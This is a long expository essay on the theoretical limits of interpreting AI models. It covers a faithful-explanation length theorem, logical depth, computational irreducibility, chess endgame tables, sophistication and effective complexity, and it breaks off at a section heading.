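Suzuki and Wang (2026) make a better argument in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* because they account for how well the model performs. They prove that four things cannot all be true: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the AI's output probabilities to any chosen accuracy. The result covers any explanation that a program can interpret, whereas earlier impossibility results dealt with particular methods, such as decision trees or scores for input features.

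Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the AI gives to answer y after prompt x. Its log-perplexity on that answer is −log₂ Q(y|x), so an answer to which it gave a probability of 1/1024 costs 10 bits. A lower figure means better performance. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x, and let |e| be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation e. Then, apart from a constant and a term of about 2 log₂ |e|,

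|e| − log₂ Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x).

The proof uses a two-part description of the answer y. The first part is the explanation e, from which a decoder can calculate the AI's probability for every possible answer. The decoder divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per answer, each as wide as that answer's probability. The second part is a binary fraction that lies inside the segment for y. A narrower segment requires more digits, and the number needed is −log₂ Q(y|x) plus a few. Together with the decoder, the two parts make a program that outputs y when given x, and by definition no such program is shorter than C(y|x). The extra term of 2 log₂ |e| accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the fraction begins.

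Averaging over the prompts and answers that occur in the environment gives the main theorem, which is that the expected log-perplexity plus the expected explanation length is at least about the expected value of C(Y|X). So if the right answers are complex and the AI predicts them well, its explanation must be long.

### How long the explanation has to be

A program can always print an answer directly, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of y. For a 6,000-character answer, the inequality's lower bound on the length of an explanation is therefore at most about 6,000 characters, or around five minutes of reading. The bound is usually far lower, because ordinary text is compressible and the log-perplexity accounts for part of the total.

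This is far from the lengths Suzuki and Wang have in mind. In an appendix, they calculate that a person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per weight. Its weights and code are a completely faithful explanation that nobody could read in a year, but the inequality for a single answer doesn't rule out a much shorter one. Suzuki and Wang point out that the inequality also applies to a global explanation, meaning one text that covers all prompts, because this must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one prompt. That still doesn't require the global explanation to be longer than one answer. This lower limit rises if the output includes a record of the network's internal states, which their definitions allow.

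Applying the same proof to many answers at once gives a stronger bound for a global explanation. To reconstruct a thousand answers, the decoder needs the explanation only once, followed by a fraction that identifies the whole series. The explanation's length plus the total log-perplexity must therefore be at least roughly the length of the shortest program that produces all thousand answers from the prompts.

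An AI could give the right number for any name in a telephone directory with a million entries. One number takes about 23 bits, so the single-answer version of the theorem requires an explanation of at most 23 bits. All million numbers together have a complexity of about 23 million bits, and the AI's log-perplexity is zero because it is always right. Its global explanation must therefore be about 23 million bits long.

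Using more answers cannot push the bound up forever. Suppose that the environment's own probabilities, P(y|x), are computable, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that computes them. The two-part description works with P just as it does with the AI's probabilities, so the complexity of a series of answers is at most about

K(P) + the log-perplexity of P on the series.

By Gibbs' inequality, no AI can have a lower expected log-perplexity than P itself. Subtracting the AI's log-perplexity from this total therefore leaves at most about K(P) on average, which is the most that the lower bound on the explanation's length can be. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the general result that, for a computable distribution, the expected complexity of an outcome exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the distribution, plus a constant. In the directory example,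 K(P) is about 23 million bits, so the bound reaches this maximum.

Suzuki and Wang explain in another appendix why K(P) itself would be the wrong measure of the environment's complexity. An AI whose explanation is shorter than K(P) cannot match P exactly, but it can come extremely close. They start with a simple distribution over answers and shift a minute amount of probability from one answer to another that takes, say, a million bits to describe. Comparing the new distribution with the old one reveals the complex answer, so K(P) must be at least about a million bits. Yet an AI that uses the old distribution has a short explanation and performs almost perfectly. If its loss is a billionth of a bit per answer, it has to give 10^15 answers before the total loss reaches a million bits. K(P) is thus an upper limit on the explanation length that the inequality can require, but good performance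 may require a far shorter explanation.

Nobody knows how large these quantities are for something like human conversation. Suzuki and Wang accept that computing the expected C(Y|X) is practically impossible. They think it is large because text generation did not work well until large language models arrived. This is only moderate evidence, because a short program might exist but be too slow to run or too hard to find. A better reason is that a model has to contain the facts it answers from memory, and so does any text from which one can compute all its answers. For models that store millions of unrelated facts, it is therefore very likely that no short text will reproduce everything they do.

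### Long explanations that people can use

Whether this makes the models uninterpretable depends on Suzuki and Wang's stated premise that "an excessively long explanation is not interpretable, regardless of its content". The argument only needs shortness to be necessary for interpretability, not sufficient. Suzuki and Wang therefore do not have to define interpretability, because ruling out short explanations also rules out interpretable ones.

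The paper argues that its theorem also excludes long explanations that are easy to follow because they are regular, such as a text that repeats "01" a million times. Such a text has a short equivalent, in this case a one-line loop, and the theorem excludes all short explanations.

Suzuki and Wang's reply is correct for repetitive text and any other text that is long only because it is redundant. It fails for the telephone directory, which has no short equivalent but is easy to use because it is in alphabetical order. Suzuki and Wang treat "regular" as meaning compressible, but a text can be both well arranged and incompressible, as most of a library is.

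Their figures for human capacity concern reading or memorising a whole text. Besides the reading speed, they cite the record for memorising digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. The directory's numbers come to about a hundred times as much, but nobody has to memorise them. An explanation has to be short only for tasks that need the whole text. Checking that nobody in the directory has a certain number is such a task, because a reader must go through all million entries unless someone has made a second copy sorted by number. Checking whether a model ever behaves in a certain way could be another, and the premise about length has more force there.

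Interpretability researchers often try to shorten the explanation a person has to read for a single input, without shortening the explanation of the whole model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents one such method, which breaks a network's weights into components and looks for the shortest description of those that affect the output on a given input. The paper cautions that the length of this description is only a proxy for how simple the computation is, and that nobody yet has a general measure of the simplicity of a component's computation.

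Suzuki and Wang note that their result covers only completely faithful explanations, so it does not apply to an explanation that gets even one probability slightly wrong. They recommend that researchers explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators assume the explanations will be incomplete. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) scores such explanations by adding their length to the amount of information needed to correct them. A short explanation that is nearly always right can therefore score better than a long one that is always right. The paper acknowledges that an explanation's complexity varies with a person's goals, prior beliefs and computing power, so the score still depends on the reader.

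The theorem also ignores running time. The program that interprets an explanation can run for any length of time, so the short program for perfect chess counts as a completely faithful explanation of a perfect player. Suzuki and Wang note that current language models and image generators reuse the same weights many times to produce one output, so the amount of computation is even larger than the number of weights. They suggest studying environments in which the right answer takes a long time to compute, even if the program for it is short.

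## Logical depth

The program for perfect chess is short, but following it would take far longer than a lifetime, and theorems about program length ignore running time. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure that takes it into account. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (Bennett, 2012) treats the programs that print a string as competing explanations of how the string came about. The shortest program is the most plausible explanation because it assumes the least, and its running time is the number of steps in the string's most plausible history. A string is deep if this history is long and shallow if it is short.

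Bennett's definition has two parameters, a time d and a significance s:

x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits.

A compressible program contains redundancy, which Bennett compares to "ad-hoc assumptions" in a scientific theory. By the usual counting argument, only about one program in 2^s is compressible by s bits. With 20 bits of significance, x could therefore arise quickly only by a coincidence of about one in a million.

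A simpler variant is enough for most purposes. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, define it as

depth_c(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and has at most C(x) + c bits.

As c grows, more programs qualify, so the depth never increases. When c is about the length of x, a program that stores x and prints it qualifies, and the depth drops to the time it takes to copy x. An object therefore has a depth for each significance level, so a single figure can mislead.

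### Why nearly shortest programs count

The survey *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) describes several definitions of depth that Bennett tried. Allowing programs a few bits longer than the shortest one makes depth less sensitive to the choice of machine, but Bennett objected that this still ignores how many programs there are of each length.

Suppose the shortest program for x is slow, and the fast ones are all 1,000 bits longer. If there is only one fast program, a short search program can find it by running the slow program to get x, then trying longer programs until one prints x quickly. The fast program is therefore compressible by nearly 1,000 bits, and x counts as deep. But if there are about 2^1000 fast programs, picking one out takes 1,000 bits, so a typical one is not compressible. Someone typing programs at random would be about as likely to hit one of them as to hit the slow program.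 Bennett's definition counts x as shallow in this case, while the simpler variant counts it as deep for any c below 1,000. Antunes and colleagues explain why the two versions are close enough for their results.

### Zeros, coin flips and the halting problem

A million zeros and a record of a million coin flips are at opposite extremes of Kolmogorov complexity, but both are shallow. A tiny program prints the zeros about as fast as any program can print a million symbols. The shortest program for the coin flips contains the record and copies it, which is just as fast.

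The first million digits of pi take a laptop about a second, so they are somewhat deeper. Bennett used pi as an informal example of depth, but it is shallow by the stricter definition for infinite sequences, which *Relativized depth* (2021) sets out. This definition compares the shortest program that prints a sequence's first n symbols within a time limit with the shortest program that prints them without one. A sequence is deep if, for every time limit that a program can calculate from n, the difference in length grows without bound as n increases. Every computable sequence, including pi, fails this test because its own program runs within some such limit. Random sequences fail it too.

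The halting sequence is logically deep. Let H_n be a string with one bit for each program of up to n bits, which is 1 if the program stops and 0 if it runs forever. For n = 100, H_n has about 2.5 × 10^30 bits. A program of about n bits can print H_n, because it only needs to contain the number of programs that stop. But it has to run all the programs until that many have stopped, and for large n that takes longer than any time limit a program could calculate from n.

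For large n, the length of any program that prints H_n within a computable time limit must grow exponentially with n. A variation on Legg's trick of doing the opposite shows this. Suppose a program shorter than m bits prints H_n within some computable time limit. Now write m programs of n bits each that share the same code and differ only in a serial number. Each runs every program shorter than m bits up to the time limit and collects the outputs. There are fewer than 2^m outputs, but 2^m possible patterns in which the m programs could stop or run forever, so at least one pattern appears in none of the outputs. Each program finds the first such pattern and stops or loops as the pattern specifies for its serial number. The true H_n records this pattern, so H_n cannot be among the outputs, which contradicts the assumption. Since the shared code has a fixed length, m can be a fixed, perhaps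 small, fraction of 2^n, and any program that prints H_n within the time limit must be at least m bits long.

Gregory Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, stores the same facts much more compactly. It is the probability that the machine eventually stops if coin flips supply its program bit by bit. The first n bits of Ω are enough to work out H_n. A program can do this by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−l) to a total whenever an l-bit program stops. Once the total reaches the value given by those n bits, no other program of up to n bits can stop, because it would push the total above Ω.

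Those n bits are incompressible, up to a constant, because anyone who has them can list everything that programs of up to n bits print, and then print a string that isn't on the list. The shortest program for the bits therefore just copies them, which makes them shallow. Bennett says Ω holds halting information in an exponentially more compact form than the halting sequence does, but is extremely inefficient to use. Finding out whether a program halts takes a one-bit lookup in H_n, but with Ω it requires repeating the whole computation. *Feasible Depth* reports that Bennett saw the halting sequence's depth as evidence that it is useful.

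Legg's smallest predictor, whose code is mostly the number h, is shallow for the same reason, although it runs far too slowly to be practical. Logical depth measures the time needed to produce an object, so a shallow program can still take an extremely long time to run.

### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. This result is called the slow growth law.

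Suppose a program f turns x into y in t steps, and y is d-deep with s bits of significance. Let p be any program that prints x in fewer than d − t steps. Running p and then f prints y in fewer than d steps, so the combined program must be compressible by at least s bits. The combined program consists of p and f, so p must be compressible by about s bits minus the length of f. This holds for every such p, so x was already (d − t)-deep, with only slightly less significance.

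For example, suppose a 1,000-bit program takes an hour to produce an object that is a century deep with 5,000 bits of significance. Then the program's input was already an hour short of a century deep, with about 4,000 bits of significance. This proof needs Bennett's own definition because, under the simpler variant, the combined program might be far longer than the shortest program for y and so would not count.

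If f also flips coins, the results become part of the combined program. Nearly all sequences of coin flips are incompressible, so the chance of gaining s bits of significance this way is about 2^(−s). For infinite sequences, *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a short proof of the law and uses it to find more deep sequences.

Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient. A single bacterium can fill the flask with bacteria within days, but without one, the nutrient will almost certainly never produce any. Adding the bacterium greatly increases the depth of the flask's contents, but the growth that follows adds little, because a thousand copies of an object are hardly deeper than one.

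Training a large model takes months on thousands of processors, so the weights may well be deep. But a long history doesn't guarantee depth. In a simple simulated system that Bennett describes, depth rises as the system develops and falls after an extremely long run, because the evidence of its history has faded and a fast program could produce the same state. Similarly, some unknown program about as short as the training script and its data might produce the same weights in an hour. Bennett notes that proving an object deep takes exponential effort and proving one shallow is impossible.

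Researchers have estimated depth only for small objects. In *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015) ran a huge number of very small programs and, for each string, recorded the running time of the smallest program that printed it. They applied the results to records of ant, fly and rat behaviour, which typically contain at most a few tens of symbols, whereas a large model's weights take up many billions of bits.

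### Short explanations and quick ones

Let x be a record of the behaviour to be explained, such as a model's answers to a large set of questions. If x has depth d at significance level c, any explanation from which a fixed program can compute x in fewer than d steps must be more than about c bits longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. So if x is deep, no explanation is both nearly as short as possible and quick to follow. Even moderate depth matters to a person working by hand, who at one step per second would need over 30 years to carry out the billion steps a laptop does in about a second.

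How much longer the quick explanation has to be depends on c. If the depth disappears at c = 400, then adding 50 characters, such as a fast formula for pi, is enough to make the explanation quick. Every quick explanation is too long to read through only if x remains deep when c is in the billions, and even then it may be usable, as a telephone directory is.

A trained network is a long explanation of its own answers that runs quickly. For someone who has the training data, the training script is a short explanation, but running it takes months. By the slow growth law, if the record of answers is deep enough, the weights that produce it quickly are deep too. The same is true of any other quick explanation, so producing one takes a long computation. But interpretability researchers start from the finished weights, so training has already done much of that computation for them.

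For people interpreting a model, the relevant quantity is the depth of a good explanation relative to the weights. Bennett calls y deep relative to x if every nearly shortest program that computes y from x is slow. Bennett also calls an object "cryptic" if finding a nearly shortest program for it, given the object, takes a long computation. For example, suppose a secure random-number generator produces a million bits from a secret 256-bit key. The program that includes the key is short and fast, so the output is shallow, but finding the key from the output would take longer than the age of the universe. A model could likewise have a short, quick explanation that nobody can find, and the model's logical depth would not indicate this difficulty.

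### Predicting a model by running it

Some critics of interpretability argue that the quickest way to predict a complex agent is to run it, so examining its internals cannot give advance warning of what it will do. They borrow Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no calculation can reach its outcome much sooner than the process itself does. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explores how this idea relates to logical depth.

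The critics claim irreducibility, which is a stronger property than depth. Depth concerns only programs close to the shortest, so a deep object can have a long program that prints it quickly. A computation is irreducible only if no faster program exists, including programs that store results worked out in advance.

A process can also take many steps and still have a shortcut. Suppose a process starts with 1 and repeatedly multiplies by 7, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large prime number. Doing this a billion times takes a billion multiplications, but repeated squaring gives the same result in about 40. Showing that a model has no such shortcut would require proving a minimum running time for every possible predictor of it, and such proofs are rare. Bennett pointed out in 2012 that nobody could exhibit a system that provably generates more depth than a polynomial in the memory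 it uses. Such a proof would have settled the open question of whether every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory can also be solved reasonably fast.

Even an irreducible process can have predictable properties. A chess player facing a much stronger program can predict who will win without being able to predict the program's moves. A one-line proof shows that a program that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 will never print an odd number, though running the program could never establish this. Safety questions are often about properties like these. People who make the argument from irreducibility usually accept that simplified models can predict some of these properties, but expect those predictions to be limited.

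A method that predicts a language model's answer to a single prompt faster than running the model would save very little time. Running the model is not enough when a question covers too many prompts to try, or when the model would be acting as an agent in the real world and could do the harm that someone wanted to predict.

### Chess endgame tables

Chess endgame tables are enormous and people struggle to understand them, but a short program can generate them by working backwards from checkmate. Each table covers every legal position with a certain number of pieces and records who wins under perfect play, usually with the number of moves to some goal.

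1. It marks every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. For captures, it looks up the result in the tables for fewer pieces.
3. It repeats step 2 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Together with the rules of chess, these instructions fit in a few pages of code, perhaps 100,000 bits. The tables for seven pieces cover about 420 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes in a compact format, more than a billion times as much as the code. Generating them took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*. A partial table for eight pieces followed in 2025. It covers only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece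 positions but takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes), according to Lichess' *Op1*, which describes full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon".

The longest forced win takes 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven, counting to checkmate. For eight pieces without pawns, ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports a record of 584 moves, counting only until the position becomes a simpler win.

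The full seven-piece table is not especially deep for its size, since the computers processed roughly 30 million positions a second. A small part of it could be much deeper relative to its size. The results for a million difficult positions would fit in about 200 kilobytes, but the known short programs would have to generate a large part of the table to compute them. Bennett similarly notes that a tiny fossil can be evidence of a very long history. However, nobody has proved that an equally short program couldn't compute these results faster.

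Understanding the program doesn't make the play understandable. Frederic Friedel's ChessBase memoir, *Frederic's chess tales (Material)*, calls the play of the six-piece tables "completely incomprehensible". From 1851, chess theorists believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops with a particular defensive set-up, until the tables showed that the bishops generally win. Lichess reports that it took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one move would have drawn an ending from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov.

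Low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't ensure understanding. A comment on the forum post *An Analogy for Interpretability* makes this point with a complete chess table, which is huge but has a short description as long as a simple rule decides which move to list when several moves win. The comment suggests that people feel they fully understand something when they know both the rule and the examples and can see how the two connect. For the endgame tables, we have both the rule and the examples, but the connection between them is a computation that takes months.

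### Dividing a deep computation into stages

Even a very long computation consists of simple steps that readers can check separately. Suppose a program runs for a trillion steps, and someone saves the complete state of the computer after every billion. A laptop can then check any of the thousand stages in about a second, by running the program from one saved state to see whether it reaches the next. The saved states make the explanation longer, and checking all of it still takes a trillion steps. But readers can divide the stages among themselves, or check only those they doubt.

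If two people run the program and get different results, they can find the mistake without repeating the run. They compare the program's state at the halfway point of each run. If the states match, the mistake is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They then split that half in the same way, and after about 40 comparisons they reach a single step, which anyone can check by hand. A deep computation takes a long time to follow, but each step can be easy to understand.

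Endgame tables can be checked in the same way. An entry that lists a position as mate in 200 moves for White is correct if White's best move leads to a position where Black, even with the best defense, is mated in 199. Checking an entry requires only the rules of chess and the entries for positions one move away. If every entry passes, the whole table is correct.

The tables also divide into larger stages that work like lemmas, intermediate results that mathematicians prove once and reuse. Someone who accepts the seven-piece tables can follow an eight-piece ending up to the first capture and look up the rest. Lichess points out that chess players naturally think this way, aiming for a simpler ending they can win.

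A stage helps a person understand only if what it achieves can be described briefly, as in "White wins a pawn and reaches a known ending." In the 584-move win, hundreds of moves pass before the position simplifies. One could record the position after every ten moves and check each stretch against a table, but a reader might learn only that White is ten moves closer to winning.

If a program scrambles a block of data a trillion times with a cryptographic function, anyone can check a stage of the computation, but they can describe it only by saying which rounds it covers. By contrast, a computer proof of the same length might consist of a few hundred lemmas with short statements, and a mathematician could use any lemma without reading its proof.

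## Sophistication

Sophistication counts only the rules in a description, whereas Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth don't separate the rules from the facts the description stores. Plus' *Information is sophistication* gives the example of the string 000011111100110011, in which every bit appears twice. A program that doubles each bit prints this string from the input 001110101. The doubling is a rule, while the order of the input bits looks random, so sophistication counts the length of the program and ignores the input.

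### A thousand flips of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and a record of 1,000 flips happens to contain exactly 900 heads. A two-part description of the record can name a set of strings that contains it, then give its position in an ordered list of that set. The set is the model and the position is the data. If the set has N members, the position takes log₂ N bits.

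The same record has many such descriptions. The figures below leave out the short fixed instructions that each one also needs.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records of 1,000 flips | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Records of 1,000 flips with 900 heads | 20 | 465 | 485 |
| The same, with 452 of the heads in the first half | 29 | 461 | 490 |
| This record alone | 485 | 0 | 485 |

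The first model leaves out the bias, so its total is about twice as long as necessary. Adding the number of heads lengthens the model by 10 bits and shortens the rest of the description by 535. Adding how many fell in the first half takes another 9 bits and saves only 4, because the split between the halves happened by chance in this record. The last model also has a short total, but only because it stores the whole record as if every flip were a rule.

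Sophistication is the size of the smallest model whose total description length, counting both the model and the data given the model, is close to the shortest possible. For this record it is about 20 bits, and the other 465 bits are incidental. A million flips of a fair coin have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but their sophistication is tiny because the model "all records of a million flips" takes 20 bits and no larger model gives a shorter total. A million zeros also have a tiny sophistication, because their whole description is tiny.

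### Kolmogorov's structure function

In the early 1970s Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a curve that shows how much each extra bit in the model is worth. For a string x, it is

h_x(k) = the smallest value of log₂ |S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k,

where |S| is the number of strings in S. For the coin record, the curve is at 1,000 when k is 10 and drops to 465 when k reaches 20. From then on it falls by one bit for every bit added to the model, and it reaches zero at 485.

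A slope of one bit per bit is always possible, because we can cut a set in half and add a bit to the model to specify which half contains x. This moves a bit from the data to the model without learning anything. A steeper drop means the model has captured a regularity. Sophistication is the point where the last steep drop ends.

Instead of the model with the shortest total description, one could choose the smallest set for a given model size, or the set in which x is most typical. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, explains that the curves for all three criteria contain the same information, apart from logarithmic terms.

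### Koppel's definition and the version for finite strings

Moshe Koppel defined sophistication for infinite sequences. In 1987, Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, described it as the size of the "projectible" part of a sequence's minimal description. Antunes (2002), in *Useful Information*, a doctoral thesis, restates the definition. It is the length of the shortest program p that meets three conditions:

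- p never hangs, whatever data it receives.
- For every n, there are data d_n from which p produces the first n symbols, and p and d_n together are within a constant of the shortest description.
- Each d_n is the beginning of d_(n+1).

The program stays the same while the data grow, so it can contain only patterns that continue to hold. For example, if every bit of an endless random sequence appears twice in a row, a program that outputs each bit of its data twice can produce the whole sequence, using one more bit of data for every two symbols.

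Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow simplified this for finite strings, as did Ming Li and Paul Vitányi independently. In the notation of Antunes and colleagues, where U(p, d) is the output of program p on data d and C is plain Kolmogorov complexity, the sophistication of x at significance level c is

soph_c(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p, d) halts for every d, and some d gives U(p, d) = x with |p| + |d| ≤ C(x) + c.

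The definition would be useless if p did not have to halt on every input. The model could be a universal interpreter, and the data could be the shortest program for x. The interpreter has a fixed length, so every string would have the same small sophistication, with all of the string's rules in the data. Requiring p to halt on every input excludes universal interpreters, because an interpreter never halts when its data are a program that runs forever.

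The condition also explains why the halting sequence H_n is sophisticated. The short program for H_n uses an n-bit count of the programs that stop. This count cannot go into the data, because a program that read it from there would run forever if the number were too large. So nearly all of the count has to be in the model, and the sophistication of H_n is close to n. The count on its own has almost no sophistication, because it is patternless.

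### What a lower limit on sophistication would mean

A lower limit on sophistication would support pessimism about interpretability more than a lower limit on Kolmogorov complexity (K) would. The million random numbers in a telephone directory add 23 million bits to K but nothing to sophistication, because they belong to the data. Suppose someone proved that every predictor above some level of ability has a sophistication of at least 10 billion bits. A reader who skipped all the incidental facts would still have 10 billion bits of rules to read, which would take two and a half years, day and night, at the reading speed Suzuki and Wang assume. Pointing to Wikipedia would be a weaker reply to this argument than to one based on K, because much of Wikipedia's length comes from separate facts. An optimist would have to argue that people can also use a very long set of rules by looking up the few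 that apply, perhaps as lawyers use statutes.

Neither Legg's theorem nor Suzuki and Wang's gives such a limit. Legg's smallest predictor is mostly one patternless number, and the long explanation of an AI that has memorised the directory would be nearly all data.

Low sophistication would give little reason for optimism about interpretability. The short program for perfect chess has low sophistication, since the model never needs to be much longer than the shortest program. Information also counts as "incidental" here if it has no pattern, even if it is important. For the bank's system with one randomly chosen exception, the model only has to include the fact that an exception exists. The 1,000 bits that identify the exception count as data, but an auditor would want exactly those bits.

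### How the significance level changes the answer

The significance level hardly matters for the coin record. Any level from a few bits up to about 500 bits gives a sophistication of 20 bits. Above 525 bits, the model "all records of 1,000 flips" also qualifies, and the sophistication falls to 10 bits.

Other strings are much less stable. Antunes and colleagues prove that for any large enough c there are infinitely many strings x for which

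soph_c(x) − soph_(c + e log c)(x) ≥ ¾ |x|,

where e is a fixed constant. The change in the significance level doesn't depend on the length of the string, so the same few bits can matter as much for a billion-bit string as for a million-bit one. Their proof finds such a string by elimination.

1. List all strings of a certain length slightly above k, and make the first one the candidate.
2. Run all programs in parallel, and cross off any string that a program shorter than k − c bits prints.
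3. Whenever a model program shorter than k − c bits has halted on all data that keep the total below k bits, cross off everything it printed from those data.
4. Whenever this removes the candidate, move on to the first string that is left.

There are too few short descriptions to remove every string on the list, so some candidate x survives. Because of step 3, x has no two-part description that is shorter than k bits in total and has a model shorter than k − c bits. But x has a program of about k − c bits, which stores the number of times the candidate changes and reruns the procedure until it has counted that many changes.

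The shortest program for x is therefore about c bits shorter than any description with a small model. The sophistication is close to the length of x at a significance level just below c, because only models nearly as long as x qualify. At a level just above c, a model that stores at most an eighth of x and copies the rest from the data also qualifies.

Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, x is almost random, because its shortest program is shorter than x by only about c bits plus a logarithmic term. Kolmogorov asked whether some strings have no good model simpler than themselves. Such strings exist at every length, and Chedid's *On Natural Representations of Objects* credits Leonid Levin with an unpublished proof from 1973. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* describes all the information in these strings as meaningful. Yet at a slightly higher significance level, nearly all of the same information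 can count as noise.

Sophistication therefore has a value for each significance level, and a single value means little without its level. The full curve of values can be informative. In an example that Antunes attributes to Vitányi, a painting has one level of regularity in its image and another in its brush strokes. The model in a near-shortest description has to capture both, but a longer description can keep only the image in the model and leave the brush strokes to the data.

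### Dependence on the machine

In their annotated slides *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans argue that sophistication should depend on the choice of machine no more than K does, because otherwise it is "an arbitrary function" of the data.

Some proposals fail this test badly. They split the shortest program for x into two parts, the name of a simpler machine followed by that machine's input, and measure the length of the first part. But a universal machine can use very inefficient names for other machines. Bloem and colleagues describe one that names machine number i with a row of 2^i zeros. A machine that normally takes 400 bits to describe would then need more zeros than the observable universe could store. K barely changes, because the shortest program can run a more efficient universal machine, but the length of the first part becomes meaningless.

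Measuring a model by the shortest program that computes it, as K does for strings, solves that problem, because a change of machine then changes each model's size by only a constant. But the significance level is a sharp cut-off, and a shift of a few bits can move a model across it. If the smallest acceptable model is excluded, the next smallest may be far larger. Bloem and colleagues show that on some machines every model except the string itself incurs a penalty large enough to exclude it, so sophistication equals K even for a record of coin flips.

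This part of the objection is weaker against the whole curve than against a single value. Putting an interpreter in front of a model program lets it run on another machine, and the combined program still halts on every input. Changing the machine therefore moves the curve by at most a constant in each direction. Any feature much larger than that constant, such as the long flat stretch for a sufficiently long record of a biased coin, appears on both machines.

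Their other objection concerns the rule that the model must halt, and comparing curves doesn't answer it. The rule excludes a universal interpreter but allows an interpreter with a step limit. Bloem and colleagues set the limit using the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function. In its usual one-argument form, its value at 4 already has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. An interpreter with this limit always halts, but it runs every program of practical interest to the end.

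Suppose this clocked interpreter takes 5,000 bits. At any significance level above that, it is an acceptable model for every string that has a shortest program whose running time is not absurdly long. The string's sophistication is then at most 5,000 bits, even if the string is a physics textbook or the weights of a language model. All the grammar and physics that a person would call rules can go into the data, as parts of the program that the interpreter runs. At lower significance levels the result depends on the machine, since a designer could build the clocked interpreter into the machine and give it a code only a few bits long.

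At a significance level of a few thousand bits or more, a lower limit of 10 billion bits could therefore hold only for objects whose nearly shortest programs all run for an absurdly long time, so sophistication is closely related to logical depth. The halting sequence is such an object, and most of its model is a patternless number that nobody could learn as a set of rules. The limit would therefore not show that a language model's ordinary rules are too long to learn. Those rules might take up billions of bits even if the language model had low sophistication.

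### Repairs and their costs

Antunes removes the significance level by turning it into a penalty. The coarse sophistication of x is

csoph(x) = the smallest value of 2|p| + |d| − C(x), over all programs p that halt on every input and data d with U(p, d) = x.

This is the length of the model plus the number of bits by which the whole description exceeds the shortest one. For the coin record, the model with 900 heads scores 20 + 0 = 20, the model of all records scores 10 + 525 = 535, and the record alone scores 485 + 0 = 485. The measure also handles the unstable strings well. It gives them a low value because a description that uses a model that mostly copies its data is only slightly longer than the shortest one.

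One drawback is that no string of n bits can score above n/2 by more than a constant. If C(x) is at most n/2, the model can contain the whole shortest program. If C(x) is larger, copying the data takes fewer than n/2 bits more than the shortest description. So at most about half of a million-bit string can count as structure.

The other drawback is that the weight of the penalty is arbitrary, and Antunes and colleagues report the objection that changing it slightly can change the result drastically. Suppose an 800,000-bit string has a complexity of 400,000 bits, and its only good descriptions are the shortest program, with everything in the model, and a plain copy, with everything in the data. Both score about 400,000. Weighting the extra bits slightly more selects the program, so the string counts as all structure, while weighting them slightly less selects the copy, so the string counts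 as all noise.

The common restrictions on the kind of model do little to repair the instability, because finite sets, computable probability distributions and programs that always halt all give the same curve up to logarithmic terms.

Another defect is that the smallest good model of a string can consist largely of halting information, which may reveal nothing about the string's own regularities. To keep models from bringing in such information from elsewhere, Nikolai Vereshchagin proposed a stricter version that accepts a model only if a short program that always halts can compute it from the string. But sophistication in this sense can be much higher than ordinary sophistication, and Antunes and colleagues note that some random experiments produce high values with non-negligible probability, even though the measure is meant to filter out chance.

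Agreeing on one standard machine would settle the values at low significance levels. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls formally identifying "natural" universal machines the most important open problem on its list, and probably the hardest. Even with such a machine, the clocked interpreter would be an acceptable model at higher levels, unless the definition also limited the model's running time.

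In *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), Bloem and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively. They prove that existing definitions are flawed, but describe their arguments against all future definitions as informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

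## Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity in 1996. Their measure lets a person decide which features of an object matter, whereas Bloem and colleagues wanted a measure of structure that depends on the object alone.

Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2004), in *Effective Complexity*, define a thing's effective complexity, in nontechnical terms, as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities". They think this is closest to what people mean by complexity in conversation and most scientific writing. In that usage, neither perfect order nor pure noise is complex. A salt crystal is simple because one rule about how its atoms repeat describes nearly all of it. A flask of gas has an enormous Kolmogorov complexity because recording every molecule's position takes many bits, but its regularities amount to little more than its volume,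 temperature and chemical composition. A bacterium has a long list of regularities because thousands of its genes do particular jobs.

### Total information

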